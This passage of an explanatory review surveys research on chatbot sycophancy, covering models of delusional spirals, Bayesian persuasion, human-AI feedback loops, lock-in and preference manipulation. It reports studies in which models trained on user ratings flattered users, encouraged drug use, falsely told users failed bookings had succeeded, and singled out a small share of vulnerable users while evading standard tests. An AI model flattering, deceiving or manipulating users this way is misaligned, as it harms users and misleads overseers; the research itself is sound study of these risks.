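Some of this danger comes from made-up claims rather than sycophancy. To separate the two, the researchers also simulated a bot that makes random claims regardless of the user's opinion. If all its replies are random, about 23% of trusting users still spiral, because they treat the claims as evidence. Sycophancy roughly doubles that share because each error leads to the next.

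### Truthful bots and warned users

Two obvious remedies are to restrict the bot to true statements and to warn users that chatbots flatter. In the model, a warned user knows exactly how the bot chooses its replies, except for its sycophancy rate. The user first considers every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely, then updates this estimate along with their belief about vaccines.

| Bot | User | Catastrophic spirals |
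|---|---|---|
| May invent data | Trusting | Rise with the sycophancy rate, up to 50% |
| True data only | Trusting | Rise with the rate, but less |
| May invent data | Warned | Much rarer; above the impartial level at rates of 0.1 to 0.5, declining from 0.6 |
| True data only | Warned | Rarer than for trusting users; above the impartial level from a rate of 0.2 |

True statements can mislead because the bot chooses which ones to mention. With two data points to choose from, it can support a false opinion unless both happen to favour the truth, which occurs only $0.6 \times 0.6 = 36\%$ of the time. So a user who says that vaccines are dangerous hears a true fact in favour of that view 64% of the time from a fully sycophantic bot, compared with 40% from an impartial one. If the user gives the false answer a probability $p$, the chance that the next reply supports it is

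$$0.64\,p + 0.16\,(1-p)$$

This exceeds one half once $p$ is above about 0.71, and the facts then tend to drive the user further from the truth rather than correct the user. Three misleading replies in a row are enough to move the user from even odds to 77%. The rules imply that about 15% of trusting users spiral with a truthful but fully sycophantic bot, so truthfulness removes most of the risk but leaves it far above 0.8%.

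### Why more sycophancy can be safer

A user who knows the sycophancy rate can discount agreement accordingly. With a bot that may invent data, the likelihood ratio of an agreeing reply is

$$\frac{\pi + 0.6\,(1-\pi)}{\pi + 0.4\,(1-\pi)}$$

Each agreeing reply multiplies the odds that the user is right by 1.5 if the bot is impartial, by 1.14 if its sycophancy rate is 0.5, and by 1 if it always agrees. Disagreement still counts in full, because only an impartial reply can contradict the user. A user who knows the rate is 0.5 would need 35 net confirmations to pass 99% confidence, compared with 12 from an impartial bot.

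The warned user has to estimate the bot's sycophancy rate from the conversation, and a moderate rate is hard to detect. Suppose the user wavers and voices each opinion half the time. An impartial bot will agree with about 10 of 20 statements. A bot with a rate of 0.3 will agree with about 13, which an impartial bot could easily do by chance, so the user may give its agreement too much weight. A bot with a rate of 0.9 will agree with about 19, including statements that contradict each other. The user soon starts ignoring it and stays near even odds, which avoids the false belief but teaches them nothing.

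This is also why a truthful bot can mislead warned users more often than one that invents facts, as Chandra and colleagues found. They suggest that selected facts make sycophancy harder to notice. Their explanation fits the arithmetic, since a truthful bot can't always find a fact that suits the user. Even a fully sycophantic one therefore agrees with a wavering user only 74% of the time.

In the model, warned users face a small but real danger. If a Bayesian reasoner starts from even odds and is right about how the bot works, the chance of ever reaching odds of 99 to 1 for the false answer is at most 1 in 99. For the warned user, this limit applies to the average over all sycophancy rates, so the chance can be above 1 in 99 at some rates only if it is below that at others. Trusting users can spiral half the time because they are wrong about the bot. The title's claim about "ideal Bayesians"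 is therefore mostly about people who reason perfectly from a false assumption.

Chandra and colleagues reply that small risks matter at this scale, since 0.1% of a billion users is a million people. They also note that two of the best-known users who spiralled came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy and carried on anyway. A warning may work less well on people than on the simulated user.

### The prosecutor and the judge

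Even someone who knows a source's strategy can be misled by it. Chandra and colleagues compare this with Bayesian persuasion, a result from economics. In the example from Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), a judge believes a defendant is guilty with probability 0.3 and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A prosecutor who wants a conviction chooses what investigation to carry out and must report its result honestly.

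A perfect investigation would lead to conviction 30% of the time. The prosecutor does better with one that always implicates the guilty and also implicates 3/7 of the innocent. It implicates a defendant with probability $0.3 + 0.7 \times 3/7 = 0.6$. Half of the implicated defendants are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. The conviction rate doubles, although the judge knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

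The judge's belief is 0.5 in 60% of cases and 0 in the other 40%, so its average is still the original 0.3. The prosecutor only changes how often the belief reaches the threshold, and this works well because the threshold is low. If the judge required 99% certainty, no investigation could raise the conviction rate above $0.3/0.99$, or 30.3%. The comparison therefore explains why a warned user is not perfectly safe but rarely enters a catastrophic spiral. A user who acts on a belief at 60% or 70% certainty would have less protection.

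### Confidence without accuracy

The second model makes no use of a threshold. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, consider a user who is looking for a pattern and has some initial data $d_0$. The user picks a hypothesis $h^*$ in proportion to its probability and tells the chatbot. An unbiased chatbot would respond with new data from the real world, and over many rounds the user would approach the truth. A sycophantic one generates an example $d_1$ that would be typical if $h^*$ were true. If the user treats the example as independent evidence, their average belief in any hypothesis $h$ afterwards is

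$$\sum_{d_1} \frac{p(d_1 \mid h)\,p(h \mid d_0)}{\sum_{h'} p(d_1 \mid h')\,p(h' \mid d_0)} \sum_{h^*} p(d_1 \mid h^*)\,p(h^* \mid d_0) = p(h \mid d_0)$$

The sum over $h^*$ equals the sum in the denominator, so the two cancel, and the user's average belief after the conversation is the same as the belief they started with.

Each user sees a run of examples that fit their own guess. If 100 users all start by giving the true pattern a probability of 0.3, then after enough examples about 30 of them will be nearly certain of the truth and about 70 will be nearly certain of something false. Everyone is then far more confident, although the group is no more accurate than before.

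To test this, Batista and Griffiths gave 557 people a version of a classic puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind them and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. An AI then showed them two more sequences, and after each one they guessed again and rated their confidence. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but 2-4-6 suggests something narrower, such as numbers that increase by two.

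| How the AI chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instruction (ordinary GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

In a fifth condition, the AI was instructed to praise participants' thinking, and 11.8% of them found the rule. The ordinary chatbot thus had about the same effect as one set up to confirm people's guesses. Most people who saw random sequences also failed to find the rule, but they became much less sure of their answers.

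Every sequence in the confirming condition obeyed the real rule, so the sycophant was truthful, but a rational person could still learn the wrong rule from it. Suppose sequences use even numbers from 2 to 20. Then 1,000 sequences satisfy the real rule, and only eight of them satisfy the narrow rule that the numbers increase by two each time. Someone who believes the examples are random should consider 8-10-12 125 times as likely under the narrow rule as under the real one. By that standard, a 9.5-point gain in confidence is modest. Participants either started out too confident to rise much further or treated the examples as far weaker evidence than an ideal reasoner would.

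Some of the comparisons are less certain. The difference in discovery between contradicting and confirming sequences could be due to chance, and 16% of people in the random condition never gave a final rating, compared with 2% in the confirming condition. Surprisingly, random sequences worked better than deliberate contradiction, perhaps because a sequence like 2-8-14 refutes "increases by two" but suggests another narrow rule, that the numbers increase by a constant amount.

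### Advice about conflicts

People care more about whether they were right in an argument than about number puzzles. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on disputes between individuals, with 2,405 participants in total. In two of them, participants imagined themselves as someone whom readers of an online forum had judged to be in the wrong. They then read an AI-written reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns.

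Endorsement made people feel more in the right, by 2.0 and 1.5 points on a seven-point scale in the imagined disputes and by 1.0 point in the real ones. Their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship fell by 1.5 and 1.0 points in the imagined disputes and by 0.5 points in the real ones. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had received endorsement apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. The endorsing replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain these effects.

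In one experiment, researchers told some participants that a human had written the reply. These participants trusted the supposed human more, but the reply's effects on feeling right and on willingness to repair did not differ detectably, as with the labels on policy messages.

The main weakness of these experiments is that they compared an endorsing AI with a disapproving one and had no group that went without advice. The gap between 50% and 75% could arise because endorsement made people less apologetic, because criticism made them more apologetic, or both. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, but participants often read them as approval.

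### Does ordinary AI advice push people further?

In an experiment in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, about 1,500 Americans each faced ten of 30 decisions, such as how much to invest in a fund or give to a stranger. They said which way they were leaning. Then they chatted for about three minutes with either an ordinary chatbot or one told to make them feel confident in their leaning, or, for comparison, had no chat.

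The ordinary chatbot brought people who initially leaned in opposite directions closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the gap between them, even though 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. People also made smaller errors on the questions that had a correct answer. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that the two groups would end up further apart, as they should have if sycophancy drove people towards their initial leaning. With the more sycophantic chatbot, 77% of considerations were supportive, and the gap was about the same as without any advice.

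This is hard to reconcile with the first model's trusting user. Each chat contained four or five replies from the AI, and four agreeing replies would move that user from 50% to 84%. The participants evidently learned something from the considerations against the view they leaned towards, and may also have discounted the flattery.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* offers a model of such discounting. The AI observes a noisy signal of the best answer and shifts its message by an amount $\beta$ towards the user's leaning. The user subtracts the shift they expect, $\bar\beta$, and gives the rest a weight $w$. If the gap between two users with opposite leanings is $\Delta\mu$ before the advice, it changes by

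$$w\,\big[\,2(\beta - \bar\beta) - \Delta\mu\,\big]$$

Only sycophancy that users don't expect pushes them apart. When the AI is exactly as sycophantic as they expect, the first term is zero and the gap shrinks. The gap without advice was 1.03 standard deviations, so the ordinary chatbot's result implies a weight of about 0.21. The more sycophantic chatbot left the gap almost unchanged, which implies that it shifted its advice by about 0.44 standard deviations more than people expected.

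The model also predicts that people who underestimate sycophancy will benefit less. Consistent with this, people who rarely used AI converged less than regular users. But regular users could differ in other ways, and nobody measured how much sycophancy participants expected. These decisions also differ from the disputes in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. A chatbot can give someone new facts about an investment, but in a quarrel it usually has only the user's account, so there is less information to offset the flattery.

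Findings also seem to conflict on whether people want more sycophancy. Participants in the conflict experiments rated the endorsing AI more highly, trusted it more and were more likely to say they would use it again. But people making the 30 decisions found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) suggests an explanation. Its participants gave a deliberately objective AI a lower rating for respect (3.66 out of 5) than a strongly sycophantic one (4.47), but rated ordinary and sycophantic AI about the same. People may dislike an AI that withholds approval but not want more approval than current chatbots already give.

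### Testing the assumptions

Chandra and colleagues argue that people can spiral if an ideal reasoner can, since an ideal reasoner should be the hardest to mislead. This doesn't quite follow, because a person who reacts to evidence half as strongly as Bayes' rule prescribes would need 23 net confirmations to reach 99% confidence, while an ideal reasoner would need 12. Such a person would learn the truth more slowly but would be harder for a flatterer to mislead. The Bayesian user also never forgets, whereas most of the effect of a persuasive conversation fades within months. On the other hand, real people may want to believe what the chatbot tells them, which neither model includes.

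The models also treat every reply as new evidence, since the simulated bot draws fresh data each round. A real conversation about one suspicion soon runs out of distinct facts, and a user who notices the repetition should stop updating their belief.

The most important assumption is probably that the user hears from nobody else. Once a trusting user is convinced of the false answer, an inventing, fully sycophantic bot confirms it in every round. An honest outside source supports the truth 60% of the time and the falsehood 40% of the time, so each report offsets only 0.2 of a confirmation on average. Offsetting each of the bot's replies would therefore take five such reports. Against a truthful sycophant, one or two would be enough. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) adds outside evidence to a different model of spiralling and likewise finds that strong enough evidence can reverse a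 false belief. On this account, spirals would be more likely when users are isolated or consult the chatbot far more often than they consult anyone else.

Users can also check a chatbot's answers, which could affect how it behaves. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) models a company that wants its AI to look reliable to users who check some of its answers. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, the company does best by moving some answers towards what users already believe. If they check all answers equally often, it does best by moving answers further from those beliefs. Sycophancy can therefore arise even if nobody rewards agreement.

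The sycophancy rate can also vary. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) describes a model by Gallacher in which the chatbot becomes more sycophantic as the user becomes more satisfied, which speeds up the spiral.

Reducing a belief to a yes-or-no question leaves out how delusions grow, because the simulated bot can only support one of two answers. A real chatbot can also propose a grander version of the user's idea, which the user may then adopt and repeat. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed some form of sycophancy, and 37.5% attributed great significance to the user or their ideas. The chatbots also often restated what the user had said and extended it.

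The logs can't show how often this happens to users in general, because the researchers selected people who reported harm and excluded logs without signs of delusion. The median conversation in the logs had only 14 messages, too few for 12 confirmations, but the participants averaged about 250 conversations each. If these people spiralled as the model describes, their beliefs must have carried over from one conversation to the next.

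### Flatterers and worried friends

People misled each other in this way long before chatbots. Chandra and colleagues mention yes-men, subordinates who tell a superior what he wants to hear, and King Lear, whose daughters' flattery leads him to disaster. A yes-man is like the bot with a high sycophancy rate, and a sensible superior should discount his agreement. But a powerful person may have few other sources, since everyone around them has the same reason to agree. People used to need power over others to get this kind of flattery, but now anyone can get it from a chatbot.

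Co-rumination is a closer match for conversations about personal troubles. Psychologists have studied this pattern among adolescents, in which two friends repeatedly validate each other's negative thoughts and become more anxious and depressed. Averaging models can't reproduce it, but Bayesian models can if each friend mistakes the other's agreement for independent evidence. Suppose both think it 60% likely that their classmates dislike them, and each treats the other as a source who is right two times in three. After one exchange, both think it 75% likely, and after a second, 86%, although neither has learned anything about the classmates.

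## Influence that passes through training

Talking to a model doesn't change its weights, but training does, and much of the training data comes from people, who write text, choose labels and rate replies. This creates a slower loop in which people produce data, a model learns from it, using the model changes people's views, and those views enter the next round of data. One group's habits can reach another group this way even if the two never meet.

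### A small bias that grows

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, reproduced one cycle of this loop in the laboratory. Fifty people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but participants answered "more sad" 53.1% of the time, a bias of about 3 percentage points. The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 judgements and tested it on 300 new sets, of which it classified 65.3% as more sad.

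A new group of 50 people then did the task alongside the network. On each of 300 trials, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could change theirs. They switched on 33% of the trials where the network disagreed. More importantly, they picked up the network's bias, which affected even the answers they gave before seeing the network's. Working alone, they had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. With the network, their first answers were "more sad" 50.7% of the time in the first block of trials and 61.4% in the last, about three quarters of the way to the network's own rate.

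The network exaggerated the bias because the human labels were noisy (only 63% were correct). A network trained to match labels does best by always giving the more likely one. Suppose people call a hard-to-read set "more sad" 53% of the time. Always answering "more sad" matches 53% of their labels. Answering "more sad" at random 53% of the time matches only $0.53^2 + 0.47^2$, or 50.2%. Glickman and Sharot tested this explanation with two artificial sets of labels. When the labels were accurate apart from a 3-point bias, the network's bias was also 3 points. When the labels were random apart from the same bias, the network answered "more sad" every time.

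Averaging models can't produce this exaggeration, but they can describe the human step, in which people moved part of the way towards the network.

In the human-only chain, 50 people took the network's place. They saw 100 of the first group's judgements and then judged ten new sets. They answered "more sad" 54.8% of the time, which was not detectably different from the first group. They probably started with about the same bias, and they could draw on a lifetime of looking at faces as well as the 100 examples. When a third group saw these people's answers, its own first answers didn't change detectably.

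The third group also paid less attention to disagreement when it came from people. To find out whether this was due to the answers or to their supposed source, Glickman and Sharot repeated the experiment with false labels:

| Source of the answers | What participants were told | Switched when the source disagreed | "More sad" in first answers, first to last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 33% | 50.7% to 61.4% |
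| Network | Person | 17% | 50.5% to 55.3% |
| People | AI | 32% | 49.0% to 54.6% |
| People | Person | 11% | No detectable rise |

Whether participants switched depended mostly on the label, but the bias they picked up depended on both the label and the answers. Those who saw human answers labelled as AI became about as biased as the people who gave those answers.

The effect was smaller in a task with moving dots. An algorithm overstated the share of dots moving to the right by 25 points. Participants' estimates shifted by about 2 points, or by 5 points in a follow-up where they worked only with that algorithm. An accurate algorithm made people more accurate to a similar degree, so the loop can also spread good judgement. But participants believed the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two had influenced them equally.

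Glickman and Sharot also used a real product, the image generator Stable Diffusion. When they asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85% of the results showed white men. After seeing these pictures, participants picked a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager 38.2% of the time, up from 32.4%. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no such increase.

Follow-up experiments by the same researchers reproduced the results with the dots and the pictures. But the face experiment tested only one round of the loop, because it didn't train a second network on the more biased judgements. It also didn't measure how long the bias lasted. If learned biases fade as quickly as the effects of persuasive conversations, many will be gone before the next model is trained. The network also learned only from one group's judgements, whereas an LLM's training data come from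 many sources, some of which correct each other.

### The lock-in hypothesis

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that many turns of the loop could lead a whole population to settle on a false belief and hold it too firmly for new evidence to change it. They criticise the earlier laboratory evidence, including Glickman and Sharot's, because tasks like sorting images into two classes are unlike ordinary use of AI.

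Their mathematical model has one LLM and $N-1$ users, who all estimate the same unknown quantity. In every round, each user makes a new, noisy measurement, shares their current estimate with the LLM and hears the LLM's pooled estimate. Each estimate comes with a confidence $q$ (formally its precision, which is one divided by its variance), and more confident estimates get more weight:

$$q_{\text{AI}}(t+1) = p(t+1) + (N-1)\,\lambda_1\, q_{\text{user}}(t)$$
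$$q_{\text{user}}(t+1) = p(t+1) + \lambda_2\, q_{\text{AI}}(t)$$

Here $p$ is the confidence that a party's own measurements justify, $\lambda_1$ is how strongly the LLM learns from each user, and $\lambda_2$ is how much users trust the LLM.

The users' one mistake is to treat the LLM as an independent source when its estimate already contains theirs. Each pass through the LLM and back therefore multiplies a user's confidence by $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$. If this product is at most 1, the group still converges on the truth. If it is greater than 1, old measurements gain weight with every pass, while each new measurement adds only a fixed amount. The errors in the early measurements then never average out, and everyone becomes ever more certain of a wrong value. With 100 users and both trust values at 0.11, the product is 1.21, and after 20 passes the first measurements have about 45 times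 their original weight.

Qiu and colleagues call this condition relatively weak because, with 100 users, the trust values only need to be slightly above 0.1. But the condition assumes that the LLM adds up its users' confidence. If the LLM gave each user a weight of $1/(N-1)$, as in an ordinary average, the product would equal $\lambda_2$, and lock-in would require people to trust the LLM more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the condition may not hold in very large groups, because people tend to give each member less weight as a group grows.

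A "false" belief in this model may also be only slightly wrong. The proof shows that the group won't converge on exactly the right value, but not how far off it will be. The users' errors are independent, so they mostly cancel out. With 100 users and equal trust in both directions, the final error would typically be around a tenth of one user's measurement error, or less. The group would settle on something badly wrong only if its members shared an error from the start, as the people judging faces did.

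In a simulation, Qiu and colleagues had 100 LLM agents discuss contentious topics from a Reddit forum, such as whether the US judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring. In every round, another LLM, presented to the agents as an expert, read all their views and sent back a summary. On all four topics, the agents' views ended up clustered near one extreme. On Ginsburg, they began divided, with an average near 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and finished around 0.9.

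Pooling opinions doesn't explain this, because the average opinion of a divided group is in the middle. The agents and the expert all ran on GPT-4.1-Nano, so they may have been drifting towards that model's built-in opinion, as the agents studied by Probine and colleagues did. They also received no outside evidence, unlike the users in the mathematical model.

The evidence from real use comes from WildChat, a set of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT through another website over about a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts in users' messages, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and measured diversity by how distantly related two randomly chosen concepts were. Among concepts related to morality, politics or religion, which were their focus, diversity fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5. On their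 main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three dates when a new version of a model replaced an old one. When they followed the heaviest users individually, diversity declined after updates on all six measures, but only two of the declines were statistically significant, and neither was on the main measure.

These results measure which topics people raise, not what they believe. Users could ask about fewer political subjects and still disagree about them as much as before. The timing is also weak evidence that training on user data caused the drops, because a new version differs from the old one in many other ways and may attract different tasks. A better test would compare the new version with an update trained without recent user data. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage and say they are not certain why the drops occurred.

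### When the person's wants change

The lock-in model concerns a question with a right answer. If an AI system changes what people want, it is harder to say whether it has served them well. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. At each step $t$, the world is in a state $s_t$ and the person is in a cognitive state $\theta_t$, which includes their preferences, beliefs and mood. The system takes an action $a_t$, which can change both. The reward is

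$$R_{\theta}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

and its subscript is the difficulty. The same action can be worth different amounts to the same person at different times, so somebody has to decide which version of the person does the scoring.

In their main example, a system can either leave a man called Bob alone or show him conspiracy theories, which turn him into a believer for as long as they keep coming. The original Bob values being left alone at +10 and being shown conspiracy theories at −100. The converted Bob values being left alone at −100 and being shown more at +100. Over two steps, the system has four possible plans:

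| Plan | Scored by the original Bob | Scored by Bob as he is at each step | Scored by Bob as he is at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave alone, leave alone | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Leave alone, show | −90 | −90 | 0 |
| Show, leave alone | −90 | −200 | −90 |
| Show, show | −200 | 0 | 200 |

Bob originally thinks the last plan is the worst of the four. After it is carried out, however, he approves of both steps and gives them a total of 200, ten times what he would have given for being left alone. Training on final approval therefore favours converting him. The system does not have to intend to manipulate anyone, because training reinforces whatever scored well.

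Scoring each step as it happens prevents this over two steps but not over three. Over three steps, showing Bob conspiracy theories throughout scores $-100 + 100 + 100 = 100$, while leaving him alone scores 30. Training a system to plan fewer steps ahead can remove the incentive to accept a low score at first in order to change someone. It can also leave out later harms, such as the loss of a reader's trust after they click on clickbait.

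Carroll and colleagues argue that the usual preference training of LLMs resembles the final column, because people judge a reply after it has affected them. The resemblance is probably weak for a paid rater comparing two short answers and stronger for a user who gives a thumbs-up after a long conversation.

Judging outcomes by a person's original preferences would protect Bob, but if he had believed in conspiracy theories from the beginning, the system would do best by keeping him that way. Carroll and colleagues also describe a fitness app that nudges a tired woman to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge beforehand but is glad of it afterwards. They give this example exactly the same numbers as Bob's, so no rule based on the numbers alone can allow the nudge and forbid the conspiracy theories.

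"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight possible objectives and finds that each either rewards some objectionable influence or is too cautious to be useful. The most cautious objective allows only plans that every version of the person considers at least as good as inaction, which in both of the paper's examples means doing nothing.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting influence instead. Developers would choose a baseline policy, estimate how a person's preferences would develop under it, and cap how far and how fast the system may move those preferences away from that path. This would limit the harm to Bob without settling which version of Bob is right. But it would restrict the fitness app just as much, and the result depends on which baseline developers choose.

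### Training on simulated users

An incentive affects a model's behaviour only if the model learns to exploit it during training. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this by repeatedly training a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other LLMs. Within a few rounds, the model encouraged drug use when users wanted support for it, agreed with extreme political views, and told users that failed bookings had gone through.

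In these cases, the model learned to please or deceive users without having to change what they wanted. A fourth setting was closer to Bob's. Simulated users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and those who tried it enjoyed it and gave better ratings later in the conversation. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more users tried the harmful thing. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setting is unrealistic, but it shows that training can produce the strategy when the ratings reward it.

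When only 2% of users in therapy-style conversations rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to distinguish them from other users. It gave them that encouragement and behaved appropriately with nearly everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often did not detect the change. Using another LLM to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings, but in the booking task the model stopped lying and instead started talking users out of booking.

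Newer work suggests that this targeting depends on the model having information about what each user wants. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, trained another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to improve the emotional state of simulated users. They varied the share of these users who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, then tested the model on 1,000 posts about personal conflicts. Reddit users had judged the writers of half the posts to be at fault.

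Before training, the model told 34% of the at-fault posters that they were not in the wrong. This share rose by 3 to 4 points for every 10 percentage points of validation-seekers among the training users, and stayed at about 34% when there were none. The model also sided more often with posters who were not at fault, and it distinguished the two groups as well as before, so it had become more lenient overall. Asking for honesty barely reduced the increase in the share of at-fault posters told they were not in the wrong. It was 11 points among those who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong and 13 points among those who didn't.

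When the model had access to each user's goal during training, it instead behaved much as in the older experiment. It endorsed at least 96% of posters who wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with at-fault posters who had other goals. Zhang and colleagues tested only small models, with simulated users and one kind of advice. If the pattern holds more widely, chatbots that keep notes about their users may be more likely to target particular users, while chatbots that have no information about their users may be more likely to be lenient with everyone.

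Evidence from real people is more limited. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead the people evaluating their answers to factual and coding questions. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users sometimes gave favourable ratings to conversations that could weaken their control over their own beliefs and choices. In a separate test on 360 artificial prompts, a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes preferred replies that could weaken users' control in this way. A favourable rating at the end of such a conversation does not show whether the user wanted those replies from the start or came to want them along the way.

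## Predicting how one person's beliefs will move

A chatbot trained on simulated users learns whatever works on them, so it matters whether they respond as people do. Checking this requires data on how people's beliefs change during a conversation. Studies usually collect ratings only before and after the conversation. These show how much a belief changed overall, but not which message changed it or whether it changed more and then partly reverted.

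In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 argue against each person's initial opinion in replies of at most 300 characters, and asked the person for a new rating after every reply. Of the 171 participants in the main comparison, 32 typed about a standard proposition, 24 discussed one by voice, 106 typed about a decision in their own lives, such as whether to leave a job, and nine controls discussed an unrelated topic. All three persuasion groups moved more than the controls, though nine people are too few for a strong comparison.

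Another 84 people discussed the claim that social media are making people stupid. A clustering algorithm divided them into 44 people who moved by about 4 points on average and 40 people who moved by about 44 points, so the overall average of 23 describes neither group. The researchers had set the algorithm to produce two groups, which it would have done with any sample, so the split is not evidence of two kinds of people.

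The people whose beliefs moved a lot did so early, then drifted partly back even though GPT-5 was still arguing. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, by contrast, a person facing a partner who never gives way approaches an intermediate opinion and doesn't turn back.

### Splitting a message into claims

An opinion usually rests on other beliefs. Moore and colleagues represent these dependencies as a Bayesian network, in which each belief's probability depends on the beliefs with arrows pointing to it. For each of 27 propositions, one LLM proposed four related beliefs and the arrows between them. A second LLM estimated how often American adults would hold each combination of beliefs, so the strengths of the links are an LLM's guesses rather than measurements of people.

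After every message, the simulated persuadee goes through three steps:

1. An LLM splits the message into at most five claims. It records which beliefs each claim addresses, how relevant it is to them, which way it pushes, and how much it relies on logic, emotion or the speaker's credibility.
2. The network updates its probabilities.
3. An LLM puts the new state of belief into words as the persuadee's next reply.

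The second step treats each claim as a piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio:

$$LR = \begin{cases} 1 + f u & \text{if } u > 0 \\ \dfrac{1}{1 + f|u|} & \text{if } u < 0 \end{cases} \qquad f = \frac{\phi}{3}\, r, \qquad u = 2(p - 0.5)$$

Here $p$ runs from 0 (the claim works against the persuader's goal) to 1 (it supports the goal), $r$ is the claim's relevance to the belief, and $\phi$ is its rhetorical force. The force depends on the simulated person, since some respond to logic, some to emotion and some to authority. A neutral claim ($p = 0.5$) has a ratio of 1 and leaves the belief unchanged. The division by 3 presumably keeps $f$ between 0 and 1. If so, a single claim can at most double the odds.

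### A small example

In a sample network from Moore and colleagues, the belief that short videos reduce people's attention span supports the conclusion that social media are making people stupid. The conclusion has a probability of 0.66 if the supporting belief is true and 0.34 if it is false. If someone gives the supporting belief a probability of 0.5, their probability for the conclusion is $0.5 \times 0.66 + 0.5 \times 0.34 = 0.5$.

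The persuader now cites a study on attention span with a likelihood ratio of 2. This raises the odds on the supporting belief from 1:1 to 2:1, or a probability of 67%. The probability of the conclusion rises only to $0.667 \times 0.66 + 0.333 \times 0.34$, or 55%.

| | Supporting belief | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | 50% | 50% |
| After one claim | 67% | 55% |
| After a second, equally strong claim | 80% | 60% |
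| If the person became certain of the supporting belief | 100% | 66% |

Belief in the conclusion moves 0.32 times as much as the supporting belief, because 0.32 is the difference between 0.66 and 0.34. An experiment that measured only belief in the conclusion would record a shift of 5 points and miss the 17-point shift in the supporting belief. Belief in the conclusion can't rise above 66%, however many studies on attention span the persuader cites. This limit is one possible reason why extra claims add less and less.

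The network also shows why the same message can affect two people differently. Someone who already gives the supporting belief a probability of 90% would raise it to 95% after the first claim, and their belief in the conclusion would rise by only 1.5 points. An averaging model cannot represent this because it describes each person by a single opinion.

### How closely the simulation matches people

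Moore and colleagues compared their simulated persuadee with two simpler ones. The first was an LLM prompted to play the persuadee and report its agreement after each message. The second also had the related beliefs and their links in its prompt, but no rule for updating them.

GPT-5.4 then read conversations and belief ratings from each source and scored how human the persuadee seemed. Real people scored 80.0 out of 100, the network persuadee 81.3, and the two simpler ones 64.7 and 64.2. The network persuadee therefore seems human to another LLM, but achieving that is much easier than predicting what a particular person will do.

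A stricter test used the 84 people who had discussed social media, because they had also rated the related beliefs before and after the conversation. The researchers started each simulated persuadee from a real person's beliefs and compared its outcome with that person's. The average error was 14.3 points for the network and 14.5 for both simpler persuadees. Using the outcome of another person with similar starting beliefs as the prediction gave an error of 15.1 points. Moore and colleagues call this a pilot result, and the differences are too small to favour any of the simulations. The test covered only one proposition, and it compared final beliefs and total changes, not the intermediate steps.

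In one of those steps, real people's beliefs drifted back, perhaps because they thought of objections. The network probably can't reproduce this, because its beliefs change only in response to the persuader's claims. They can drift back only if the persuader says something that undermines its own case.

The network did better when the persuader offered no arguments and just repeated that the proposition was true or false. Its beliefs moved 6.9 points less than when GPT-5 argued, whereas the two LLM persuadees' beliefs moved 7.6 and 9.8 points more. In one conversation about internet censorship, an LLM persuadee's rating went from 3 to 92 after bare repetition but stayed at 3 when GPT-5 argued. The network's resistance is partly built in, because it gives little force to assertions with little logic, emotion or credibility. Moore and colleagues didn't try bare repetition on people, but the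 conspiracy experiments suggest that people need evidence.

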